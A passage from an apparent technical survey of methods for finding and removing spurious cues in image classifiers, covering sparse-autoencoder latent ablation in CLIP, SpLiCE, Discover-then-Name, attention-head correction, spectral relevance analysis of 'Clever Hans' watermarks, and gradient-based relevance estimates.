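The selection formula can pick latents for the class instead of the cue when the two are correlated in the training images, as they are in any dataset with a shortcut. In the usual Waterbirds training set, 1,057 of the 1,241 images with a water background show waterbirds (85%), compared with 56 of the 3,554 with a land background (1.6%). Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird. Its average activation is 0.85 on water backgrounds and 0.016 on land backgrounds, so it passes any threshold up to 0.83. The method would then remove a latent that CLIP needs to recognise waterbirds on land.

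The same problem could make the CelebA result look better than it is. Most blond people in the usual training set are women, so the formula may also select latents for "woman", and removing those would make CLIP more likely to label a blond man as a man. Joseph and colleagues' example images for the selected latents do show blond hair, which suggests that at least some of them are hair latents. Comparing images with and without the cue within each class would avoid the problem.

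The direction of the comparison also matters. Joseph and colleagues define the Waterbirds cue as a water background, so the formula as written selects latents that are more active on water. These latents should be nearly inactive in a picture of a waterbird on land, where the land background misleads CLIP. However, Joseph and colleagues describe the selected latents as capturing "land/water backgrounds", so they may have run the comparison both ways.

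Their third experiment avoids this confusion between cue and class. CLIP often mislabels a photograph with a misleading word written on it, for instance labelling an object a tiger because "tiger" is written across the picture. To find the latents that respond to writing, they compared photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with copies to which they had added words. The two sets show the same objects, so a latent whose activation differs between them must be responding to the writing. They also included latents with similar directions, for a total of 495, about 1% of the dictionary.

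Ablating these latents in the last layer raised accuracy on three collections of such pictures from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67%, and 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 points. An existing defence, which trains an extra token to put before the class name, reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same collections. The ablation gives the clearest of the three results, but it depends on being able to add the cue to any image, which is much harder with a background or hair colour.

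### Removing gender from the embedding

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) used the usual CelebA setup, removing gender latents and then classifying images by hair colour. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on CLIP's final image embeddings, chose the latents whose values differed most between labelled images of men and women, and removed them in two ways.

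The standard way is to set those latents to zero and use the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original embedding. The other way keeps the original embedding x and subtracts only one direction, v, which combines the encoder weights of the chosen latents:

$$x' = x-\frac{x\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

The measure of gender imbalance is how far the mix of men and women among retrieved images differs from the mix in the whole dataset. The measure of hair-colour classification is ROC-AUC for the worst-performing group, a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

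| Removal | Gender imbalance (lower is better) | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Set latents to zero | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Subtract one direction | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Subtract one direction, with adjusted weights | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Setting the latents to zero roughly halved the imbalance but left hair-colour classification little better than chance. The latents that separate men from women may also carry information about hair, or the SAE's reconstruction may have already lost some of that information. Stevens and colleagues avoid the second problem by adding back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Without that step, or a test of the reconstruction with no latents removed, a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to removing the latents alone.

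The result also depended on how Bărbălau and colleagues chose the latents. When they instead used a linear classifier trained to predict gender, zeroing the chosen latents raised the imbalance to 0.26, more than double the original value.

### SpLiCE: a dictionary made of words

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) use CLIP's text embeddings of common words and phrases as the dictionary instead of training one, so every entry has a name from the start. The vocabulary is the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions, after filtering out near-duplicates.

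CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image embedding from each image and the average text embedding from each word. It then looks for a small set of words whose weighted sum approximates the image embedding z:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The columns of C are the word embeddings, and w contains one weight per word. This objective is close to the SAE's training loss, but C is fixed, and the method solves for w separately for each image. With the penalties that Bhalla and colleagues use, 5 to 20 words have a weight above zero. The weights can't be negative, because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning.

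On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on the word weights, then removed the land background by setting the weights for "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and any phrase containing "forest" to zero. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 0.48 to 0.60, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. They don't report results for the two groups with water backgrounds, so the overall effect is unclear.

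In a second edit, Bhalla and colleagues deleted the concepts "glasses" and "eyewear" from CLIP's representations of CelebA images. CLIP's accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while its accuracy on gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. With trained linear classifiers, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.59 on glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 on gender. Some information about glasses remained in both cases.

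SpLiCE can also reveal cues without attribute labels. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common words for the class "woman", and a manual check found that at least 70 of the class's 600 images showed women in bikinis, in underwear, or partly undressed. As with ConceptScope, this finds a bias in the data but doesn't show that a classifier uses it.

The fixed vocabulary limits what SpLiCE can find. Its reconstructions are often no closer to the original embeddings than those from a dictionary of random directions, although they retain most of CLIP's classification accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in the embeddings that has no meaning in words. Losing that information is harmless when describing photographs, but a classifier could use it as a shortcut, for instance a slight blur or the colour balance of one camera.

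*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* later compared two kinds of learned dictionary on the same two Waterbirds groups. Removing SAE latents raised accuracy on images of waterbirds on land by 5%. Removing concepts found with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce the computation between layers, raised it by 23%.

### Discover-then-Name: editing the classifier

Like SpLiCE, the method of Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Discover-then-Name* (2024), ends with named concepts, but it learns the dictionary first. They trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on CLIP's final image embeddings of about three million captioned web images, without using the captions. They then named each latent c after the word whose text embedding is most similar to the latent's direction p_c:

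$$\text{name}(c)=\arg\max_{v}\ \cos\big(p_c,\,T(v)\big)$$

Here T is CLIP's text encoder and v ranges over the 20,000 most frequent English words. In a survey with 22 participants, latents whose directions matched their names poorly often had no recognisable common theme.

The last step is to train a linear classifier on the latent activations. This makes the whole system a *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier that first describes an image by named concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone:

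$$\text{score}_y(x)=\sum_c w_{y,c}\,f_c(x)$$

Setting the weight w_{y,c} to zero removes concept c from the decision about class y. Because the score is a sum, this changes it by exactly the amount attributed to the concept. The model is slightly less accurate than a linear classifier on the original embeddings, scoring 72.9% on ImageNet compared with 73.3%.

For the Waterbirds test, Rao and colleagues used a version in which every training image has the matching background, so there are no bias-conflicting images to learn from. They kept only the five largest weights for each class, and sorted the ten latents by hand:

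- **Landbird:** "sparrow", "parrot" and "crow" are bird concepts, while "forest" and "clic" are not.
- **Waterbird:** "gull" and "ducks" are bird concepts, while "landing", "beach" and "canoeing" are not.

They then removed either the other concepts or the bird concepts, without retraining the classifier. The table gives the accuracies from *Discover-then-Name*.

| Group | All ten concepts | Bird concepts only | Other concepts only |
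|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Landbird on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Overall | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

This shows clearly that the classifier used the background, and it required no background labels. Someone who had never thought about backgrounds would notice "forest", "beach" and "canoeing" in a list of ten concepts for telling birds apart. The list can only be that short because the task is simple, and a reader can't judge a concept from a name like "clic".

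Even when it uses only bird concepts, the classifier does 20 points worse on waterbirds on land than on water, and 10 points worse on landbirds on water than on land. The bird latents therefore seem to carry some background information. The "gull" latent, for example, may be more active when there is sea behind the bird. Rao and colleagues warn that such associations in CLIP are likely to persist in the dictionary, citing a "plane" latent that is active on an airport terminal.

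Removing weights can also shift a model's predictions towards one class. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) removed the background weights from a different concept bottleneck model trained on Waterbirds. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose by 40 points, but accuracy on waterbirds fell by 23 points on land and 53 on water. The edit had mostly made the model more likely to predict "landbird". Retraining it on the bird concepts alone improved accuracy on both bias-conflicting groups, by 10 and 6 points. Ablation results should therefore cover all four groups, since a gain in one may only reflect a shift towards one class.

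### Correcting attention heads without a dictionary

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) edits existing parts of the network. Each layer of a vision transformer has several *attention heads*, which move information between patches. CLIP's final image embedding is a sum that includes a separate contribution from each head, so we can calculate how far each head pushes the answer towards "waterbird" or "landbird".

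Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, looks only at bias-conflicting images and compares those that CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. Let V_wrong and V_right be each head's share of the influence on the answer in the two sets. The heads blamed for the shortcut are those for which

$$V_{\text{wrong}}-V_{\text{right}}>\gamma$$

where γ is a small threshold that filters out noise. Heads with a large difference in the other direction help CLIP recognise the bird. The method replaces the output of the blamed heads with their average over the dataset, so that it no longer varies between images. It then strengthens the helpful heads along directions that describe differences between the two kinds of bird, which come from a list written by GPT-4o.

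The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for three sizes of CLIP.

| Change | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Neutralise the blamed heads | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Strengthen the helpful heads | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, with random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

The random heads are a more demanding control than random latents because changing them clearly affects the output. In all three models, strengthening the bird information helped more than removing the background information, so part of the problem is probably a weak signal from the bird, which ablating background latents can't fix.

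Like Joseph and colleagues, Yeo and colleagues used group labels on the validation set. When they replaced the true background labels with CLIP's predictions, worst-group accuracy was 61.8%, 75.5% and 73.7%, so only the small model needed the true labels. They left out CelebA because they found no significant gender bias in CLIP's predictions on it.

The next table compares the methods when they only remove something. The figures are for waterbirds on land, except those from Yeo and colleagues, which are for the worst group.

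| Source | What it removes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues, relaxed | SAE latents in layer 5 | 22.4% | 36.6% |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Words for land backgrounds | 48% | 60% |
| Rao and colleagues | SAE latents used by a linear classifier | 57.5% | 71.3% |
| Yeo and colleagues, small model | Attention heads | 49.7% | 62.5% |

The gains are all between 12 and 14 points, but they can't be used to rank the methods because the CLIP models, classifiers and starting points differ. Removal also isn't the best way to make a classifier robust. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, trained background-independent representations on synthetic images and exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy with no bias-conflicting images in the Waterbirds training data. The advantage of a dictionary over an attention head is that it gives the cue a name and reference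 images.

Yeo and colleagues also found that the heads that best represent the background differ from those that cause the bird classification errors. When they changed the task to naming the background and repeated the search, a different head ranked highest. Ablating the heads from this second search reduced CLIP's ability to name the background much more than ablating the heads that cause the bird errors. They conclude that the latter heads link the background with the type of bird, rather than representing the background alone. Selecting latents because they are more active on water or land, as Joseph and colleagues do, could therefore miss part of what causes the errors. For gender and occupation, however, the two searches found the same heads.

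## Watermarks and graffiti: cues tied to one class

In Waterbirds, water suggests one class and land suggests the other, but many real cues occur in only one class, such as a watermark that appears only on photographs of horses. FACTS and ConceptScope both benefit from every class in NICO++ having its own context, so their scores on that dataset may not predict how well they find single-class cues. Examining the classifier's errors may not reveal the watermark either, because if no other class has it, the dataset contains no images that the watermark could cause the classifier to mislabel as horses.

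### The source tag on horse photographs

The best-known example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two classifiers on it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the local texture in several regions of the image and passes the summary to a linear SVM. The network was much better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.1% against 60.0%. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks images that contain an object above those that don't.) On horses, however, the two were almost equal, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

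About a fifth of the horse photographs came from the same online source and had its copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. The Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on this tag. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years without noticing the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.

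They saw the tag in heatmaps made with *layer-wise relevance propagation*. This method starts with the classifier's score for a class and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each unit in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here R is the relevance of a unit and z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. At the end, every pixel has a relevance, and these add up to the original score. For many horse photographs, most of the relevance was on the tag.

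Editing the pictures confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture a horse. Across the test set, it also recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones.

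Here, the bias-conflicting images are the horse images without a tag, which make up about four fifths of the class. The classifier still recognised many of them, partly by using a second cue, the wooden hurdles at riding tournaments.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Nobody can look through a heatmap for every image in a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps so that a person needs to look at only a few examples from each group. It takes one class at a time:

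1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, which turns the collection into a graph.
4. Use the graph to estimate how many separate groups there are, and assign each heatmap to one.

The fourth step uses the graph's Laplacian matrix, L = D − W. The entry w_ij is 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and D is a diagonal matrix containing each heatmap's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups of heatmaps with no links between them.

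Suppose there are five heatmaps. Three highlight a horse and are all linked to each other, and two highlight a tag and are also linked. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely completely separate. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 connects the two groups, the second eigenvalue rises to about 0.08, but the jump to the third is still obvious. SpRAy looks for this jump, the *eigengap*. (Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version of L, which allows them to compare classes of different sizes.)

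For the Fisher vector classifier and the class "horse", SpRAy found four groups:

- a horse with its rider
- a source tag on upright photographs
- a source tag on wide photographs
- hurdles and other riding equipment

The tag probably forms two groups because it falls in different cells of the grid depending on the photograph's shape. Lapuschkin and colleagues found only one connected group when they applied SpRAy to the network's heatmaps or to the photographs themselves. The tag covers too few pixels to affect how similar two photographs look, but it can account for most of the relevance in a heatmap.

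The eigenvalues also help decide which classes to examine first. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, "horse" came first for the Fisher vector classifier and "boat" second. The classifier recognised boats mainly by the water around them, and the boats themselves often counted as evidence against the class.

SpRAy also found a cue that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. This put plain blue bands above and below a plane in a clear sky, and the network had learned to treat these bands as a sign of an aeroplane. Filling the bands with random noise sharply lowered the aeroplane score, and padding photographs without aeroplanes with plain sky-blue bands raised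 it. Because the padding created this cue, nobody could have found it by looking at the original photographs.

Comparing accuracies is not enough to tell whether a classifier uses the hurdles. Both classifiers found a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier uses the hurdles, while the network relies on the horse and its rider. Photographs with hurdles often show the horse from the front in mid-jump, a view that the network handles well.

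### The "carton" watermark

The ImageNet class "carton" has a similar problem. Some of its training images have a watermark in Chinese characters, usually at the centre, and often a web address or timestamp in the bottom right corner. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that an earlier study used SpRAy to show that VGG16, a standard ImageNet network, recognises cartons partly by the Chinese characters.

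*Mark My Words* (2023) found that the Chinese watermarks affect many other ImageNet classes, and that all the pretrained networks in the study were sensitive to them. Developers often fine-tune such networks for other tasks, and the new classifier may inherit this sensitivity. The study also found that leaving out the features that respond most strongly to watermarks reduced reliance on the watermarks without a significant loss in performance.

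In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) added an artificial watermark to ImageNet images and measured its effect on accuracy. During training, they penalised differences within each class between the average features of images with and without a labelled attribute. The penalty raised accuracy under a shift in the watermark by 23.0 points compared with otherwise identical training. This gain suggests that a network can lose at least that much accuracy when a watermark stops predicting the class. The real "carton" watermark may have a smaller or larger effect, depending on how many images carry it and how visible it is. The penalty requires someone to know about the cue and label it.

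Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look for watermarks and other misleading cues by removing each of an image's 196 patches in turn and recording how much the probability of the correct class falls. A vision transformer can process an image with a missing patch, so they don't need to fill the gap with grey, which could itself affect the output. They use neither heatmap clustering nor a dictionary, and argue that heatmaps can be unreliable because some methods produce plausible ones even for networks with random weights.

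They then divide the largest drop outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop inside it to get a score. Suppose removing a patch of watermark lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.80 to 0.62, while removing the most important patch of the object lowers it to 0.71. The drops are 0.18 and 0.09, so the score is 2, and the watermark matters more than any part of the object.

Kang and colleagues applied this to three vision transformers on ImageNet's validation images, leaving out 11,221 images where the box covers nearly the whole image. For a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the average score was 0.64 on images that all three models classified correctly and 0.94 on images that at least one got wrong. Some of the highest-scoring images had watermarks. But the highest-scoring classes among correctly classified images included "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball".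 Any classifier would have to use the surroundings to recognize such tiny objects, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut.

The score also depends on where the cue is. A watermark at the centre of a carton photograph would probably be inside the bounding box and count as part of the carton. Removing one patch at a time may also understate the effect of a watermark that covers several patches, because the network can still detect the rest.

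### A graph of latents

A heatmap shows where a cue is, but a person still has to identify it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses SAE latents, which come with reference images that can help with this. Its *residual replacement model* rewrites a vision transformer as a graph of latents that runs from the first layers to the predicted class.

The researchers trained a top-k SAE on each layer's *residual stream*, the set of patch vectors that every layer reads and adds to. They did this for three transformers: CLIP, one trained on ImageNet labels, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They examined 200 latents per layer in each model, about 6,600 in total, and noted what each seemed to respond to. Early layers mostly had latents for colours and lines, and later layers had more for objects.

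In the graph, each node is a latent, with its activation averaged over all patches. One extra node per layer stands for the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Each edge connects a latent u to a latent d in the next layer, and its importance is an estimate of how much u affects the class score through d:

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u-u')$$

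Here m is the class's score minus the average score across all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. Suppose u is "graffiti" and d is "freight car". If one more unit of "freight car" raises m by 2, and one more unit of "graffiti" raises "freight car" by 0.5, then a "graffiti" activation of 3 with a median of 0 gives an importance of 2 × 0.5 × (3 − 0) = 3.

A graph with every edge would be unreadable, so the method works backwards from the class and keeps only k latents per layer. It starts with the k latents in the last layer that matter most for the class score. In each earlier layer, it keeps the k latents whose edges to those already chosen have the largest total importance. A latent that affects the score only through latents outside the graph is therefore left out. The calculation takes a few seconds per image.

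These importances are computed from gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers, so the method corrects for the noise. To test the graphs, the researchers measured how much of the class score the selected latents account for on 1,500 ImageNet images. For the transformer trained on labels, the selected latents accounted for 94.1%, compared with 64.9% for latents chosen by a simpler method and 30.2% for random ones. These figures combine graphs of many sizes, up to the whole dictionary, so they don't show how much of the score a small, readable graph would explain.

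### Graffiti behind "freight car"

The researchers then applied the method to seven ImageNet classes for which an earlier study by Neuhaus and colleagues had reported misleading cues. For each class, they took one image that contained the cue, built a graph with three latents per layer, and looked for a latent that matched the cue. In the graph for "freight car", a "freight car" latent in the last layer received input from three latents in the layer before: "container" and "wheel", which are parts of a freight car, and "graffiti", which is not.

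They found a matching latent for all seven classes and ablated it:

| Class | Ablated latent |
|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder |
| Freight car | Graffiti |
| Koala | Eucalyptus |
| Fireboat | Water jet |
| Hard disc | Label |
| Gondola | House or river |
| Racket | Tennis court or player |

For each class, the test used images that show the class and images that show only the cue, such as graffiti without a freight car. It measured AUC, the probability that a random image of the class gets a higher score for that class than a random image of only the cue. The comparison method, SpuFix, finds and suppresses misleading cues by analysing all the training images of a class.

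| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One latent ablated per class | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

Ten freight cars and ten graffiti-covered walls make 100 pairs of one car and one wall. At the average AUC, the original model would rank about 85 of these pairs correctly, and the edited model about 90. Ablation achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement, even though the researchers chose each latent from a single image.

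This is good evidence that the transformer relies on these cues, because the dictionary describes the classifier's own activations, as it did in Joseph and colleagues' experiments on CLIP. The images that show only the cue serve the same purpose as the sports car with the pasted tag, but they are natural photographs.

The edit may hurt accuracy on the seven classes more than the overall figure suggests. These classes make up only 0.7% of ImageNet, so the edited model could do noticeably worse on freight cars without graffiti, or on koalas, and overall accuracy would barely change. Accuracy on each of the seven classes would be a better measure. The table also has no control, such as ablating an equally important latent unrelated to the cue, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing the graffiti in particular. Some of the latents are also mixed. The one for "racket",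 for example, responds to both tennis courts and players, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The cues were also easier to find here than they would be in practice, because the researchers knew which classes had a problem and chose images that contained the cues. The experiment therefore shows that the graph contains a known cue, but it doesn't show that someone would spot an unknown one.

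### Labour and reach

SpRAy needs no dictionary, and its eigenvalues suggest which classes to look at first, so a person may only have to check a handful of groups in a few classes. The residual replacement model needs SAEs that take hours of computing to train, and a graph with three latents in each of 11 layers has 33 latents to interpret for a single image. Different images of a class may also produce different graphs, but the same latents appear in many graphs, so their descriptions can be reused. A graph also needs only one image, while SpRAy needs enough similar heatmaps to form a group.

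The two methods also miss different cues. In its original form, SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it works best for a cue that stays in the same position, such as a tag in the corner or padding at the border. Graffiti can be anywhere on a freight car, and its heatmaps would overlap with those for the car. SpRAy can partly avoid this by clustering the relevance of units in deeper layers, which may separate two cues in the same place. However, a person can no longer view these maps as pictures.

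The residual replacement model doesn't depend on position, since it averages over patches. It also ranks latents by their effect on the class score, so the latent for a small watermark can rank highly if it matters to the prediction, whereas ConceptScope's filters would probably remove it. But this works only if the SAE has a separate latent for the cue and someone recognises it. The paper's example latents include watermarks, but its test did not cover "carton". Plain blue padding would be harder to recognise, because its latent might look like one for "sky".

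### How well the methods hold up

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy and five correction methods under difficult conditions, using small ResNet-18 classifiers trained from scratch.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
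| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast of each hospital's images |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

For the first four datasets, Delzer and Bender used only 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of the images, so each bias-conflicting group had eight training images and two validation images. In Waterbirds, each such group has at least 56 training images.

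Four of the correction methods need to know which images contain the cue, so Delzer and Bender ran each of them once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. Two of the four are standard methods that don't use explanations. One, from Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. The other retrains only the final layer on equal numbers of images from each group, which could mean as few as 32 images in total because the smallest group has eight.

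The other two first find the direction v that separates images with and without the cue. They compare only images of the same class, so v doesn't pick up the class itself, a risk in the way Joseph and colleagues selected latents. One method, P-ClArC, then replaces each activation a with

$$a'=a-\big(v\cdot(a-z)\big)\,v$$

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the cue. Every image then has the same amount of the cue. The other, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to changes along v.

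The fifth method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), doesn't need these labels. It uses an image generator to change each picture slightly until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher, either a person or an unbiased model, then judges whether the true class changed too. If the generator only made the watermark bolder and the person is still not smiling, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. This fills the bias-conflicting groups, so CFKD can work even if those groups start out empty.

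The methods that use explanations (CFKD and the two based on v) generally did better than the two standard ones, and CFKD was the most consistent. Bender helped develop CFKD, so a test by another group would be valuable. CFKD shifts the labour to the teacher, who has to judge the altered pictures.

SpRAy had difficulty with complex cues and very small groups. It works well when half the images of the digit 0 are red, since the heatmaps then form two clear clusters. Gender is harder because a classifier can infer it from hair, beard, eyebrows, chin and make-up, so the heatmaps share no single pattern. Very small groups are a problem for any clustering method, since eight images may not form their own cluster.

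Delzer and Bender also found that choosing settings and comparing corrected models was unreliable with the small validation sets. The measured accuracy of a two-image group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a single image can decide which model looks best. Choosing an ablation threshold for SAE latents by worst-group accuracy would have the same problem with groups this small. Joseph and colleagues chose theirs this way, but with much larger groups.

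## Red backgrounds in melanoma detection: ranking latents by their effect

A latent can be strongly active in an image without affecting the classifier's answer. ConceptScope selects latents by their activations, as do Joseph and colleagues, so both can pick latents like this. Ablation measures the effect directly, but it requires rerunning the rest of the network for every latent and every image. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, estimate all of these effects at once and use the estimates to look for unexpected cues in CLIP. They also applied the method to a melanoma classifier and found that the classifier relied on a reddish tint as evidence against melanoma.

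### Estimating an ablation

CLIP's last transformer layer produces one vector for the whole image. CLIP normalises this vector, converts it into the image embedding, and computes the embedding's cosine similarity y with a text embedding t. Dreyer and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on the last layer's output vector, each with 30,000 latents, of which at most 64 are active per image.

They define the *relevance* R of latent j as the amount by which y falls when the latent's activation a_j is set to zero. For a small change in a_j, the change in y is roughly the size of that change times the derivative of y. Ablation changes the activation by −a_j, which gives the estimate

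$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

A single backward pass, the calculation also used to train networks, gives the derivatives for all latents. Researchers first used this shortcut on language models, where it is called *attribution patching*.

The estimate is exact when y depends linearly on the activation, as in the toy example from the first section. Cosine similarity isn't linear, because it divides by the length of the image vector. If we leave out the normalisation layer and give the text embedding t and each latent direction v_j a length of 1, the estimate becomes

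$$a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}=\frac{a_j}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(v_j\cdot t-y\,\frac{v_j\cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets measures how well the latent's direction matches the text. The second term is a correction, because a more active latent also lengthens the image vector, which dilutes everything else in it.

Suppose the vector for a photograph of a gull has length 10 and a similarity of 0.30 to "waterbird". The table shows four of its latents, with invented numbers. Their directions are perpendicular to each other and to the rest of the vector.

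| Latent | Activation | Match with text | Estimated effect | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed foot | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| Beak | 2 | 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.096 |
| Water | 3 | 0.3 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| Sky | 4 | 0 | −0.048 | −0.027 |

For the beak latent, the estimate is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.30 × 0.2) = 0.088. Ablating the latent lowers the dot product with the text from 3 to 2 and the vector's length from 10 to 9.80, so the similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.204, a drop of 0.096. The estimate is less accurate for latents that make up a larger part of the vector, but here it ranks all four correctly.

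The "match with text" column is the *logit lens*, another technique from language models. It compares the latent's direction with the text as if the latent were the only thing in the image. This ranks the webbed foot first, although ablating the beak has about three times the effect. The logit lens also gives a latent the same score for every image, including those in which it is inactive. Ranking by activation alone puts the sky first, even though removing the sky would make the image *more* similar to "waterbird".

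### Deletion and insertion tests

Dreyer and colleagues tested the estimates on 5,000 ImageNet images, 50 from each of 100 classes. In the deletion test, they ablated each image's ten highest-ranked latents one by one and tracked the similarity to the class name, which should fall quickly if the ranking is good. In the insertion test, they set every latent to zero and restored the latents in ranked order. The similarity should then rise quickly, again if the ranking is good.

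Rankings that used gradients did best overall, and a random order did worst. Multiplying the logit lens by the activation worked about as well as the gradient for deletion, but often worse for insertion. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that interactions between latents, which the logit lens ignores, matter more when only a few latents are present. Averaging the gradient over ten steps takes more computation, but was generally better once many latents had been removed. In the two largest CLIP models, some of the most active latents seemed to have no effect on the class score or even to lower it, like the sky in the example.

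To get one ranking for a whole class, they averaged the estimates over images of that class. When they used 500 random images instead, every ranking that relied on these averages got much worse, and the plain logit lens performed best. A webbed-foot latent, for example, is inactive in most random images, so its average relevance across them is close to zero even if it matters a lot for gulls.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ran a similar test on four language models. They ablated single latents and checked whether the output moved in the predicted direction. Gradient estimates had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on how the latent's activation and the output vary together. The second range is below chance partly because those predictions used only the network's state at the end of the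 prompt and were often zero, which counted as wrong.

Guo and colleagues also found that latents chosen by attribution usually changed the output more than latents chosen by difference in average activation, the method Joseph and colleagues used. But attribution's estimates of these effects are only reliable for moderate changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed latents to five times their highest observed activation, most of the real effects differed from the estimates by more than half.

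### Two alarms

Many latents that are relevant to a classifier's predictions are harmless. For example, a gull classifier should rely on beaks. Dreyer and colleagues use two automatic checks to flag the suspicious ones.

The first alarm looks for latents that are relevant to a prediction but match none of the expected labels. A separate CLIP model embeds the images in which the latent is most active, and the average x̄_j of these embeddings gets a match score for every label t on a list:

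$$s_j(t)=\cos(\bar x_j,\,t)-\cos(\bar x_j,\,t_{\text{empty}})$$

Here t_empty is the embedding of an empty text, so a negative score means that the label fits worse than the empty text. The alarm goes off if the relevance is above one threshold and the highest match score is below another.

They used the class names of ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, as the list of labels and found latents for clip art, computer game graphics, US states, watermarks and car logos. They weren't explaining a particular prediction, so they used high activation as a substitute for relevance. The results therefore show what CLIP represents, but not whether these latents affect its answers. The choice of labels also affects which latents are flagged. A "grass" latent would match the label "grass", so in a cow classifier it would be flagged only if the list were limited to what a cow should look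 like.

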